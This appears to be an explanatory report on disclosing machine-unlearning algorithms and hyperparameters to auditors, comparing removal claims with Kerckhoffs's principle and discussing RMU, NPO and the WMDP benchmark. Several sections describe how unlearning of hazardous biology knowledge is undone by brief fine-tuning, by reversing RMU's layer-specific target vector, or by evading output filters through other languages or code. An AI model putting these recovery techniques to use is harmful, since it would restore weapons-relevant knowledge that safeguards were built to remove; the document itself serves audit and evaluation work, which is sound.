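# Disclosing unlearning algorithms and hyperparameters to auditors

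## Unlearning, removal claims and what auditors see

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses specified knowledge, or the influence of specified training data, without retraining it from the start. It began as a privacy technique. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers wondered how a company could honour such a request after training a model on that data along with data about thousands of other people. Whether the article applies to trained models is still under debate. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how, with generative AI, researchers and policymakers have also come to look to unlearning to deal with copyrighted material and with knowledge that might help someone make a weapon.

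A removal claim is a developer's statement that a model no longer contains specified knowledge. An auditor is someone outside the company who has to judge whether the claim is true. The auditor might have access only to a chat window, or to the model itself. The developer might also offer method disclosure, which means sharing the unlearning algorithm, its code, its random seeds or its hyperparameters, or letting the auditor run the procedure. Hyperparameters are the settings chosen for a run, such as which layer of the model to edit and how strongly.

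### What unlearning changes

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions fit the training text. When a user sends a prompt, the model turns the words into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic with its own weights. The numbers each layer outputs are called activations. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. An auditor can therefore find no trace in the activations of the knowledge a developer claims to have removed, and still be wrong to conclude that it is gone from the weights.

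Developers cannot delete just one fact from a model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as entangled with one another across many weights, so an edit aimed at one can damage others. The clean method is to remove the offending documents from the training data and train a new model. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", a phrase that Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep in quotation marks. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and it only removes documents. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something close to him, and knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule can be a pattern spread over many documents.

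*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning formally. Suppose a developer trains a model with algorithm A on dataset D and wants it to forget a subset D_f. Exact unlearning turns the original model into one that is statistically indistinguishable from a model that A would produce from D without D_f. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model close to that one, in either its weights or its behavior. Shankar and colleagues consider exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models, so in practice a claim to have removed data from such a model rests on an approximate method.

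Approximate methods typically use two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains data on which the model should behave as before. The method trains the model to perform badly on the forget set, or disrupts its internal representations of that data, while preserving its behavior on the retain set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used scientific papers from PubMed as its biology forget set and Wikitext, a general collection of text, as its retain set. Because Wikitext contains little that would help the method separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology, the model's accuracy on introductory virology dropped sharply along with its accuracy on hazardous biology.

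### Removal and suppression

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) illustrate the main distinction with a simple example. Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The developer runs an unlearning method and finds that the model now picks 1948 or 1949 at random.

Two different things could lie behind this. Perhaps the weights no longer hold any trace of the year. In that case they would look just the same if the true answer had been 1949. Or perhaps the year is still there and the edit has only blocked the way from the question to the answer. Deeb and Roger make the test of true removal exact: if Y is the correct answer and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, which means that knowing the weights gives no help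 at all in guessing the answer. They restrict this to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. (Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to answer for that.)

Suppression means that the knowledge stays in the weights but the model no longer shows it under ordinary use. Bogen and colleagues use the word a little more broadly, for any measure that keeps content out of a model's outputs, including a filter added at the end. Under either definition, a person typing questions sees the same thing whether the developer removed the fact or suppressed it, but someone who can modify the weights may see a difference.

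Most unlearning methods probably don't fully remove the targeted knowledge. Shankar and colleagues distinguish behavioural suppression, weakened knowledge inside the model that can still be partly recovered, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one that never saw the forget set. None of the families of methods they reviewed reached true forgetting. Their survey covers work up to mid-2026, mainly on methods that adjust weights by gradient training.

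Removal claims vary in strength. The stronger claim is that the knowledge is gone from the weights. The weaker claim is only that recovering it takes at least a stated amount of effort, such as a certain amount of further training. A single failed recovery attempt is weak evidence for the stronger claim, but it can be decent evidence for the weaker one if the attempt was serious.

### How developers score a removal

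WMDP-Bio is the usual test of a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues commissioned from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover its precursors and related topics, on the theory that a model that can't answer them won't know the more dangerous material either. There is some evidence for this. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

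Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, which is the target for a removal. A score far below 25% should worry an auditor, because a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if it can still identify it. The number of questions depends on the version, so scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset.

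A developer could also reach 25% on WMDP-Bio, which is chance, by damaging the model's general abilities. The usual check against this is MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, on which chance is also 25%. A good removal lowers the WMDP-Bio score to about chance and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. Many researchers add MT-Bench, which scores longer written answers and so detects a loss of fluency that multiple choice would miss.

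Li and colleagues compare their own method, CUT (called RMU in most later work), with an older method, LLMU. Accuracies are percentages.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

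LLMU reduced general ability more than it reduced the hazardous knowledge. CUT brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio close to chance and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points on the smaller model and 3.9 on the larger.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, fold both sides into one number:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in utility) / (original WMDP-Bio − chance)

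Utility is a weighted average of MMLU (one quarter), a similar exam called AGIEval (one quarter) and MT-Bench (one half). A score of 1 means chance performance on the hazardous questions and no loss of utility, and the original model scores 0. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26 and reduced utility by about 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. Another method, gradient difference, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 0.25, but scored only 0.17 because the model could barely write a fluent answer afterwards.

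*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still scores unlearning with WMDP and MMLU, using Wikitext as the retain set. But all of these tests only mark a model's answers to questions, so they can't separate removal from suppression. Li and colleagues recognized this problem and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read the right answer from the model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger are not persuaded. They argue that such a probe can find what is present in the activations but is too weak to detect what is in the weights, and that people who wrote the right prompts could still get hazardous knowledge from models treated with RMU.

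### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually brief and on a small amount of new text. Companies often do it to adapt a model to a task. It is also a good test of removal. A model can't learn a fact from text that doesn't contain it, so if brief fine-tuning on such text brings the fact back, the fact was still in the weights.

The difficulty is making sure that the training text doesn't contain the answer. Deeb and Roger used facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random. They unlearned all of the facts, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. Knowing the year of one event barely helps with guessing the year of another, so any improvement on the 157 has to come from what the weights already held. For facts learned in the model's main training, the unlearned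 models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, whichever unlearning method was used.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after either LLMU or RMU. Che and colleagues undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Under the most effective tampering attack, the WMDP-Bio score of their representation rerouting model, which had an unlearning score of 0.96, rose from 0.26 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 before unlearning. Li and colleagues concede that CUT doesn't prevent relearning in models whose weights are public.

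If fine-tuning recovers the knowledge, that is strong evidence against a claim that the model no longer has it. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the unlearning method may have been designed to make fine-tuning slower or more difficult. Deeb and Roger point out that tests which count the steps to recovery do badly against such methods. An auditor who knew that the developer had used one would presumably be more suspicious of a failed attempt and try something else.

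### What an auditor can hold

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds partial access to the system's internals, for instance some of the activations but not the weights. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including methodology, source code, documentation, hyperparameters, training data and the results of internal tests.

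Details of the unlearning method fall under outside-the-box access, which covers methodology (here, the algorithm), training data (the forget set), hyperparameters and code. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a flaw if they have details of the attempt, such as the data used and the weights from before and after it, and this argument fits unlearning closely.

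An auditor can have a model's weights without knowing how the developer carried out the unlearning. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, white-box access lets an auditor fine-tune the model, attack its activations and study its internals, but it does not by itself let them evaluate the developer's methodology or data, or use its source code. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository, with a note that the publisher has removed hazardous biology knowledge, is in this position. They can run WMDP-Bio and fine-tune the model for as long as their budget lasts, but they have to guess which layers the developer edited, what it used as a forget set, and whether it trained the model to withstand fine-tuning.

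Conversely, a developer might send an auditor a full technical description of its unlearning run, including the code, but keep the weights on its own servers. The auditor can read the code, notice a poorly chosen retain set, and even run the same procedure on a public model and attack the result, but can't test the model that the claim is about. In the same scheme, outside-the-box access alone doesn't even let an auditor run a set of test questions.

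An auditor can have either the weights or the method and lack the other. Here, an "informed" auditor has the method and a "blind" auditor lacks it. The fine-tuning results show that a blind auditor with the weights can already do quite a lot, so a developer might reasonably ask what the auditor gains from also knowing how the removal was done.

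## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it asks of a removal claim

Cipher designers faced much the same question about disclosure long before language models existed. They concluded that a good cipher should protect a message even from an enemy who knows exactly how the cipher works. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the nineteenth-century Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines it as the rule that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

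The key is the part of a cipher that its users choose. If the method is to replace each letter of the alphabet with another, the key is the list of which letter replaces which.

If Kerckhoffs's principle carries over to unlearning, a removal claim should hold up even against people who know how the developer did the removal. But a cipher relies on a secret key, and it isn't obvious that an unlearned model has an equivalent.

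### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon wrote

Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), wrote for French army officers. He was interested in a system that an army's commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time, and he set six requirements for it. Nobody disputed three of them: the system had to work over the telegraph, one person had to be able to carry and operate it, and it had to be easy to use. The other three were controversial:

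- The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
- It must not require secrecy, and the enemy must be able to get hold of it without causing trouble.
- Correspondents must be able to share and remember the key without written notes, and to change it whenever they like.

Kerckhoffs explained that "secrecy" referred to the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, and not to the key. The French army relied on a code dictionary, and he thought that too many people would have to carry one. His argument didn't depend on treason, because an officer could lose his copy in battle. He recounted that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

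Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treated a cipher as a set of transformations, where the key i selects the transformation T_i that turns a message M into a scrambled text, or cryptogram, E = T_i M. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole set and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy will find out any system eventually. Under this assumption, a system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended recipient.

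### An assumption, not a duty to publish

Neither version of the principle obliges anyone to publish a method. Schneier (2002), in his computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, argues that a designer should make sure publication would do no harm, and then decide separately whether to publish. Kerckhoffs did want openness, and he urged the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. But he gave a further reason for this, that officers who had studied how to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that give keys away.

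The principle also allows the secret that encryption needs, which should be one that people can protect. Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes encryption as trading the insecurity of a communication link for the insecurity of a key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire.

It also helps if the key is easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people constantly quote the requirement about secrecy but often forget the one about changing keys. The two belong together because correspondents whose key is stolen can choose another and keep using the same system, but if the stolen secret is the system itself, they need a new system.

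### Looking for the key

An unlearned model has a key in Kerckhoffs's sense if some small secret protects the knowledge, the developer can replace that secret after a leak, and everything else about the model is safe to reveal.

Looking for a key in unlearning is odd, because a sender encrypts a message so that somebody can read it later, while a developer who removes knowledge from a model wants nobody to be able to read it. If a key to the model exists, whoever holds it can get the knowledge back, so the developer has locked the knowledge up without removing it. The claim that the knowledge is gone can be true only if there is no key.

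In the comparison with ciphers, the knowledge a developer wants to keep from people corresponds to the message, not the key. It is often not secret either, since Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from published papers. Private data may be secret, but it can't be replaced after a leak as a key can, because a patient can't get a new medical history.

**The random seed.** Many unlearning methods use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. RMU is a good example. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, give the quantity that it minimises on the forget set:

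ℓ_f(θ) = E[ ‖M_θ(x) − c·v‖² ]

Here x is a piece of text from the forget set, and M_θ(x) is the model's activations at one of its middle layers for that text. The vector v is random but fixed during the run, and the number c sets the strength of the edit. Training pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, c·v. A second term, calculated on the retain set, discourages changes to everything else.

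The seed determines v, so someone who has the seed knows exactly what noise the developer added. But the protection doesn't depend on hiding v. Someone who has the weights can run a lot of hazardous text through the model, average the activations at each layer, and probably get a good estimate of v. They may not even need v, because brief fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back without it.

An auditor has a different reason to care about the seed. As *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) points out, a developer who may draw fresh random numbers for every check, and who isn't bound to the original training procedure, could in principle produce outputs that pass without deleting anything. So the auditor wants the developer to commit to a seed. (Certified unlearning is a real exception, because its proofs rely on random noise that the developer has to keep secret.)

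Many companies keep their model weights secret, which protects the knowledge in them because nobody can fine-tune a model they don't have. But secrecy would protect that knowledge equally well if the developer had done no unlearning. In Shannon's scheme, the unlearned weights correspond to the cryptogram, which he assumed the enemy could intercept. A developer who releases a model makes its weights available to everyone.

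The original weights, from before the unlearning, are more sensitive because they contain the knowledge in full and can also reveal what the developer removed. Experiments in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) used the original and unlearned models together to recover features and labels of the removed data, even when the unlearning was exact. A developer should keep the original weights secret, but they are an unprotected copy of the knowledge, not a key to the unlearned model.

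Hyperparameters are the most plausible candidate for secrecy because they are small, the developer chooses them, and an attacker would want to know them. But some researchers already assume that they won't stay secret. *CRFU* (2025), which proposes a defence against leaks of erased data, assumes an attacker who can only query the model but knows the learning and unlearning algorithms and can reproduce the training by stealing the hyperparameters.

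### How much a secret method is worth

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an attacker knows of 8 unlearning methods, and that the developer could have applied any of them at any of 30 layers with any of 10 plausible strength settings. The secret is then one of 8 × 30 × 10 = 2,400 combinations. Shannon's approach allows this kind of count because a codebreaker who doesn't know the type of cipher can treat the type as part of the key.

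Cryptographers measure keys in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The 2,400 combinations come to about 11 bits, while an ordinary modern key has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. If testing one combination takes an hour, the attacker can try all 2,400 in a hundred days on one machine, or in a day on a hundred machines. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

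Even 11 bits is probably an overestimate. Developers may well reuse settings from published papers, and an attacker would try those first. An attack designed for a strength of 6 may also work at 7, whereas a 128-bit key with one wrong bit is useless. The developer can't easily fix this by adding more settings, because each choice among ten options adds only about 3.3 bits. Reaching 128 bits would take 36 more independent choices.

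This count doesn't cover a new method. If the developer has invented something nobody else has thought of, the attacker can't include it in a list of methods to try. This may protect the model better than 11 bits would, but nobody can say by how much, and the protection could end when an employee changes jobs or another researcher has the same idea. Shannon considered the case of an entirely new system, to which the enemy can't assign any probability, and still told designers to expect the enemy to learn it.

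It is also hard to hide that the developer used unlearning at all. Chen and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from four models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters, using either RMU or another method called NPO. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the unlearned models from the originals by their outputs, and it was over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge. The classifier detects only that a model has undergone unlearning, not which method the developer used, but Chen and colleagues worry that it would help attackers choose which models to target.

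The larger problem is that the developer can't change the key of a released model. People who have downloaded the weights will keep them, whatever the developer publishes next. A company that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the unlearning with different settings and replace the model. But Kerckhoffs, who thought changing keys was essential, also warned that an army would be wrong to count on it in the confusion of a long campaign.

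Schneier advises treating an algorithm that has to stay secret as part of the key. A secret unlearning method is a poor key because it is small, everyone who worked on the unlearning run knows it, and it can't be changed once the model is released. Schneier acknowledges that some systems have no single key. Airline security, for example, depends on dozens of secrets, such as the design of the cockpit door and the settings of the bomb scanners, that can't be reduced to one. He concludes that such systems are fragile. An unlearned model seems to be one of them if it is safe only while its method, layer, strength and forget set all stay secret.

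### The argument from absence

Call a claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights an absence claim, and a claim about the effort of recovering it a cost claim. For absence claims there is a short argument that secrecy shouldn't matter:

1. A developer who makes an absence claim asserts that the knowledge is gone from the weights.
2. If the knowledge is gone from the weights, knowing the method gives nobody a way to get it out of them.
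3. So if someone who learns the method can then get the knowledge out of the weights, the knowledge was there all along, and the claim was false before anyone disclosed anything.

A removal claim is like a claim that a safe is empty. If the safe is empty, the owner can give out the combination without losing anything. If someone uses the combination and finds money inside, the claim was already false before they opened the safe.

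The argument implies that if a developer's absence claim is true, revealing the method does not risk exposing the removed knowledge. A developer could still keep the method secret and be making a true claim.

The first premise is a definition, so any doubt must be about the second, where the meaning of "gone" matters. Deeb and Roger's test is zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, which is essentially what Shannon called perfect secrecy. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the cryptogram doesn't change the enemy's probabilities for the possible messages, though someone with the key can still read the message.

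Take the founding year of the World Health Organization again, and suppose the only candidates are 1948, written as 0, and 1949, written as 1. A devious developer flips a coin, counting heads as 0 and tails as 1, and stores a 0 in the weights if the coin and the year match and a 1 if they don't. Both years are still equally likely to someone who sees only the stored digit, so the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. But anyone who also knows how the coin landed can work out the year.

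The second premise is false on this reading of "gone". We can fix this by requiring that the weights carry no information about Y even for someone who knows everything about the procedure, including its random choices. If S stands for all of that knowledge, the condition is I(U(θ), Y | S) = 0, and the second premise follows from the definition. A developer would have to use the coin trick deliberately, and RMU does not use it, but the trick shows why a claim of absence has to be true for everyone, including the developer.

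Cryptographers have proposed similar definitions of unlearning. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines it as a game in which an adversary tries to distinguish the unlearned model from a control model. The natural control is a model that never saw the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if no adversary with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. The definition follows the standard test for ciphers, in which the adversary knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) proves that a certified method limits how well any adversary, even one with unlimited computing power, can do at a related game. These guarantees hold even if the adversary knows the algorithm.

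### Relearning

Disclosure can also help an attacker in a way that doesn't count against the removal claim. If the developer discloses the forget set along with the algorithm, an attacker can fine-tune the model on that set. The model will probably regain the knowledge, but a model that had never seen those texts would also learn it from them. Related material can have a similar effect, since a model trained on enough ordinary virology may work out some of what the developer removed.

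An auditor who recovers the knowledge after disclosure also has to show that it came from the weights. Deeb and Roger's test does this by fine-tuning the model on some facts and checking whether it recovers other, unrelated ones. The auditor could also compare the model with a control model that never saw the material. If both need a thousand steps of fine-tuning to learn it, the comparison gives no evidence that the unlearned model retained anything. If the unlearned model needs only fifty steps and the control needs a thousand, some of the knowledge was probably left in the weights.

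A developer can sensibly worry about disclosing the forget set, which might be dangerous even if the removal were perfect, because the texts themselves are dangerous. The algorithm, the layer and the strength setting contain no biological information, so disclosing them doesn't carry that risk.

### Cost claims

A claim that knowledge has been removed entirely is hard to defend, for the reasons that Deeb and Roger and others have found, so a careful developer is more likely to claim that the knowledge is hard to recover. The argument from absence doesn't apply to this claim, because the developer admits that the knowledge may still be in the weights. Secrecy does make recovery harder, since part of the work is finding out how the developer suppressed the knowledge.

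Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful here because claims about a cipher's security are also claims about how much work it takes to break. Kerckhoffs conceded that a system that is safe in enemy hands can't be mathematically indecipherable, and asked only that it be indecipherable in practice. His principle adds that the designer should count the work for an enemy who already has the system.

The same approach works for unlearning. Using the invented numbers from before, suppose an attacker needs up to 2,400 hours to find the right combination of method, layer and strength, and then 10 hours of fine-tuning to recover the knowledge. The developer could claim that recovery may take about 2,400 hours, but if somebody leaks the method, the figure drops to 10. A claim that recovery takes at least 10 hours would still be true after the leak. If the developer also wants credit for secrecy, it can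 give both numbers and label them.

One might reply that 2,400 hours is still a delay, and that delay is useful. Kerckhoffs had to answer almost the same argument. Some authorities held that military orders mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy that long to break it. He thought this was wrong for two reasons:

- Some messages stay important for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him.
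- Once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key.

Both of these apply to unlearning, perhaps more strongly. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't go out of date quickly. And once someone has recovered that knowledge from a released model, they can upload the repaired weights for others to use without repeating the work.

Delaying attackers is worth more when a company keeps the model on its own servers and can replace it. A company that expects to replace its model in six months might reasonably count the delay from a secret that lasts a year. It should still say so, because an auditor who reads "at least 2,000 hours" will probably assume that the figure measures the model's own resistance to attack, when most of it reflects how little outsiders know.

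### Three invented models

Suppose three developers each announce that they have removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model. Someone who asks about it in a chat window gets no useful answer from any of the three models.

A developer might leave the weights unchanged and add a separate program that reads each answer and blocks the hazardous ones. A claim that the hazardous knowledge is absent from the model would then be false, and an auditor could tell from a one-sentence description of the method. If the developer released the weights, anyone could run the model without the filter and recover the knowledge with almost no effort.

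If the developer keeps the weights and offers only the chat service, a user who knows about the filter might try to get around it by asking for an answer in code or in another language. If the filter stops even people who know how it works, the developer can reasonably claim that the information is hard to extract through the service. The developer can also update the filter whenever someone gets past it. This makes the filter more like a replaceable key than a secret unlearning method is once the model has been released, although the developer has removed nothing from the model.

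If the developer has used something like RMU, so that hazardous text produces a fixed random vector at one layer, the model's answers may hint at it. When Chen and colleagues asked a 34-billion-parameter model treated with RMU about a plague attack, it produced a string of broken words, though it answered a question about clustering algorithms well. A model that had never read about plague would probably have written a fluent wrong answer.

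An informed auditor can learn more from the formula. It rewards any change to the weights that makes the model's activations match the vector when it reads hazardous text. The model can therefore satisfy it by recognising the topic and scrambling its activations, without losing the knowledge. An auditor who has the layer and the vector could train the model to stop producing that vector at that layer. If the knowledge comes back without the auditor having taught it, the claim that it was absent was false from the day the developer made it. The developer might still be able to make a claim about how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge, but that claim would have to allow for an attacker who knows the layer.

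For the clean model, the developer removed the hazardous documents from the training data before training began. The developer can publish how it chose the documents, and even which ones they were, without helping anyone extract their contents from the weights. An attacker could find the same documents and train the model on them, but the knowledge would then come from the documents.

Disclosure could still show that this developer's claim was false when it was made. The search terms may have missed a third of the relevant papers, or the model may be able to work out the hazardous steps from ordinary chemistry. But if the developer was thorough, it has good reason to explain its method, because the explanation is most of its evidence.

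### Telling the auditor and telling the public

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what an enemy could do if he knew the method. A developer can test this without revealing the method to real attackers by giving it in confidence to one auditor, who then tries to recover the supposedly removed knowledge as a well-informed attacker would.

Publication is a separate choice, which Schneier considers worthwhile under two conditions. A community must be able and willing to examine the system, and others on the same side must be able to learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions, but he thinks missile guidance doesn't, because few friendly people could use the information and potential enemies could, so a government does better to tell only those who should know.

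Unlearning seems to fall somewhere in between. There is a good case for publishing the algorithm, because many researchers test unlearning algorithms and many developers could use better ones. The forget set may be more like missile guidance if it amounts to a reading list on dangerous pathogens.

Each auditor who learns the algorithm is one more person who might leak it, and Kerckhoffs did worry about how many people hold a secret. How much a leak would matter depends on what the developer has claimed. If the knowledge is gone, a leaked algorithm does no harm. If the developer has estimated how much work someone who knows the algorithm would need to recover the knowledge, a leak doesn't change that estimate. The developer has to revise the estimate only if it assumed the attacker didn't know the algorithm. So when a developer refuses to describe its algorithm to an auditor, saying that disclosure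 would make the model unsafe, the auditor has learned that the claim depends on secrecy. The developer may also have commercial reasons for refusing, but those don't affect whether the removal worked.

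## What there is to disclose about an unlearning run

A developer who agrees to describe its method to an auditor might hand over one word, or a folder with every file from the project. From least to most revealing, it could disclose:

- the family of method, such as RMU
- the loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible
- the hyperparameters
- the training-time adversary, if there was one, meaning a simulated attack that the developer trained the model to resist
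- the code and the random seeds
- the record of every run the developer tried, including the ones it threw away

An auditor can't recover much of this from the unlearned weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says one limitation of RMU is that its changes to a model are as hard to interpret as any other weights. An auditor who also had the original weights could subtract one set from the other to see where the developer had edited the model, but would still have to guess what the edit was for.

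RMU and NPO are good examples because Chen and colleagues treat them as representative of the two main approaches to unlearning in language models. RMU changes the model's activations, and NPO makes hazardous answers less probable.

### The family of method

An auditor can sometimes tell from the method's name alone that the knowledge is still in the model, as with the blocking program in the invented example. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts is another such method. It puts a filter in front of the model and leaves the weights unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) left it out of a comparison of ways to unlearn hazardous knowledge, although it had the best scores.

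If the method changes the weights, knowing its type helps the auditor decide where to look first. For RMU that is the activations in the middle of the model, and for NPO it is the probabilities of particular answers.

### What RMU minimises

The loss function is more precise. Li and colleagues define RMU with two losses and a weight that balances them:

L_forget = E[ (1/L_f) Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² ]

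L_retain = E[ (1/L_r) Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² ]

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The forget loss is the one given earlier, written out for each token t (a word or piece of a word), with a random vector u of length 1 in place of v. L_f and L_r are the numbers of tokens in a text. M_updated(t) is the edited model's activations at a chosen layer ℓ, and M_frozen(t) is an untouched copy's activations at the same layer, so the retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text near their original values. Li and colleagues think the method works because the later layers can't process the large activations that the forget loss produces.

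An auditor who has the formula can give the model hazardous text in another language or an unusual format and measure whether its activations still move towards c·u. If they don't, the edit probably doesn't cover that kind of text.

An auditor who has read one line of the recipe for u can also guess most of its direction without the seed. Li and colleagues draw each entry of u at random between 0 and 1, then scale the vector to length 1. The entries average 1/2 before scaling and their squares average 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between u and the vector whose entries are all equal is about (1/2)/√(1/3), or 0.87. That is an angle of roughly 30 degrees, whatever the seed, whereas two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always about 90 degrees apart.

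An auditor can't determine the loss function from the name of the method family alone. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that sets the target's length for each text according to the size of the original model's activations. Another variant, RSV, adds random noise to the original activations, so hazardous texts don't all end up at the same point. An auditor told only that a run used "a form of RMU" might look for one shared target, fail to find it, and draw the wrong conclusion.

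A developer's explanation of why its method works is also less reliable than the loss. Li and colleagues first released CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text in a direction that was supposed to make the model respond like a novice. They later found that the results came from making the activations larger, not from the direction. They replaced the direction with a random vector and called the simplified method RMU. An auditor who relied on the first explanation would have thought that CUT made the model more ignorant.

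### What NPO minimises

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, start from a simpler method called gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes the training text more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. The trouble is that it keeps pushing just as hard after the model has lost an answer, and the model soon produces gibberish. NPO uses this loss instead:

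L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β) ]

Here x is a question and y its answer in the forget set. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the edited model gives to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a reference model, which is the model before unlearning. The number β is an inverse temperature, and it controls how soon the pressure eases off. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO pushes on each answer with a weight of

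W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, the edited and original models give an answer the same probability, so W is 1. Once the edited model gives the answer a tenth of its original probability, W is 0.18 if β is 1, but still 0.89 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

This loss alone does not protect the model's other abilities, so Zhang and colleagues also test a version with a retain loss, L_RT = −E[log π_θ(y|x)], computed over the retain set. The retain loss is lower when the model gives the answers in that set higher probability.

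The formula shows an auditor that NPO penalises particular answers, and only relative to how probable they were before unlearning. It doesn't directly train the model to forget the same fact when it is worded differently, so the auditor should test the model with paraphrased questions.

### The data behind the formulas

Both losses are averages over a forget set, so the formulas are incomplete without that set. For RMU, Li and colleagues used the text of scientific papers. Łucki and colleagues ran NPO on questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote from the WMDP documents. "NPO on WMDP" could therefore refer to quite different training data.

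Li and colleagues' biology forget set included the papers they had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. WMDP-Bio therefore tests whether the model lost the content of those papers, and an auditor who knows this would add questions based on other papers.

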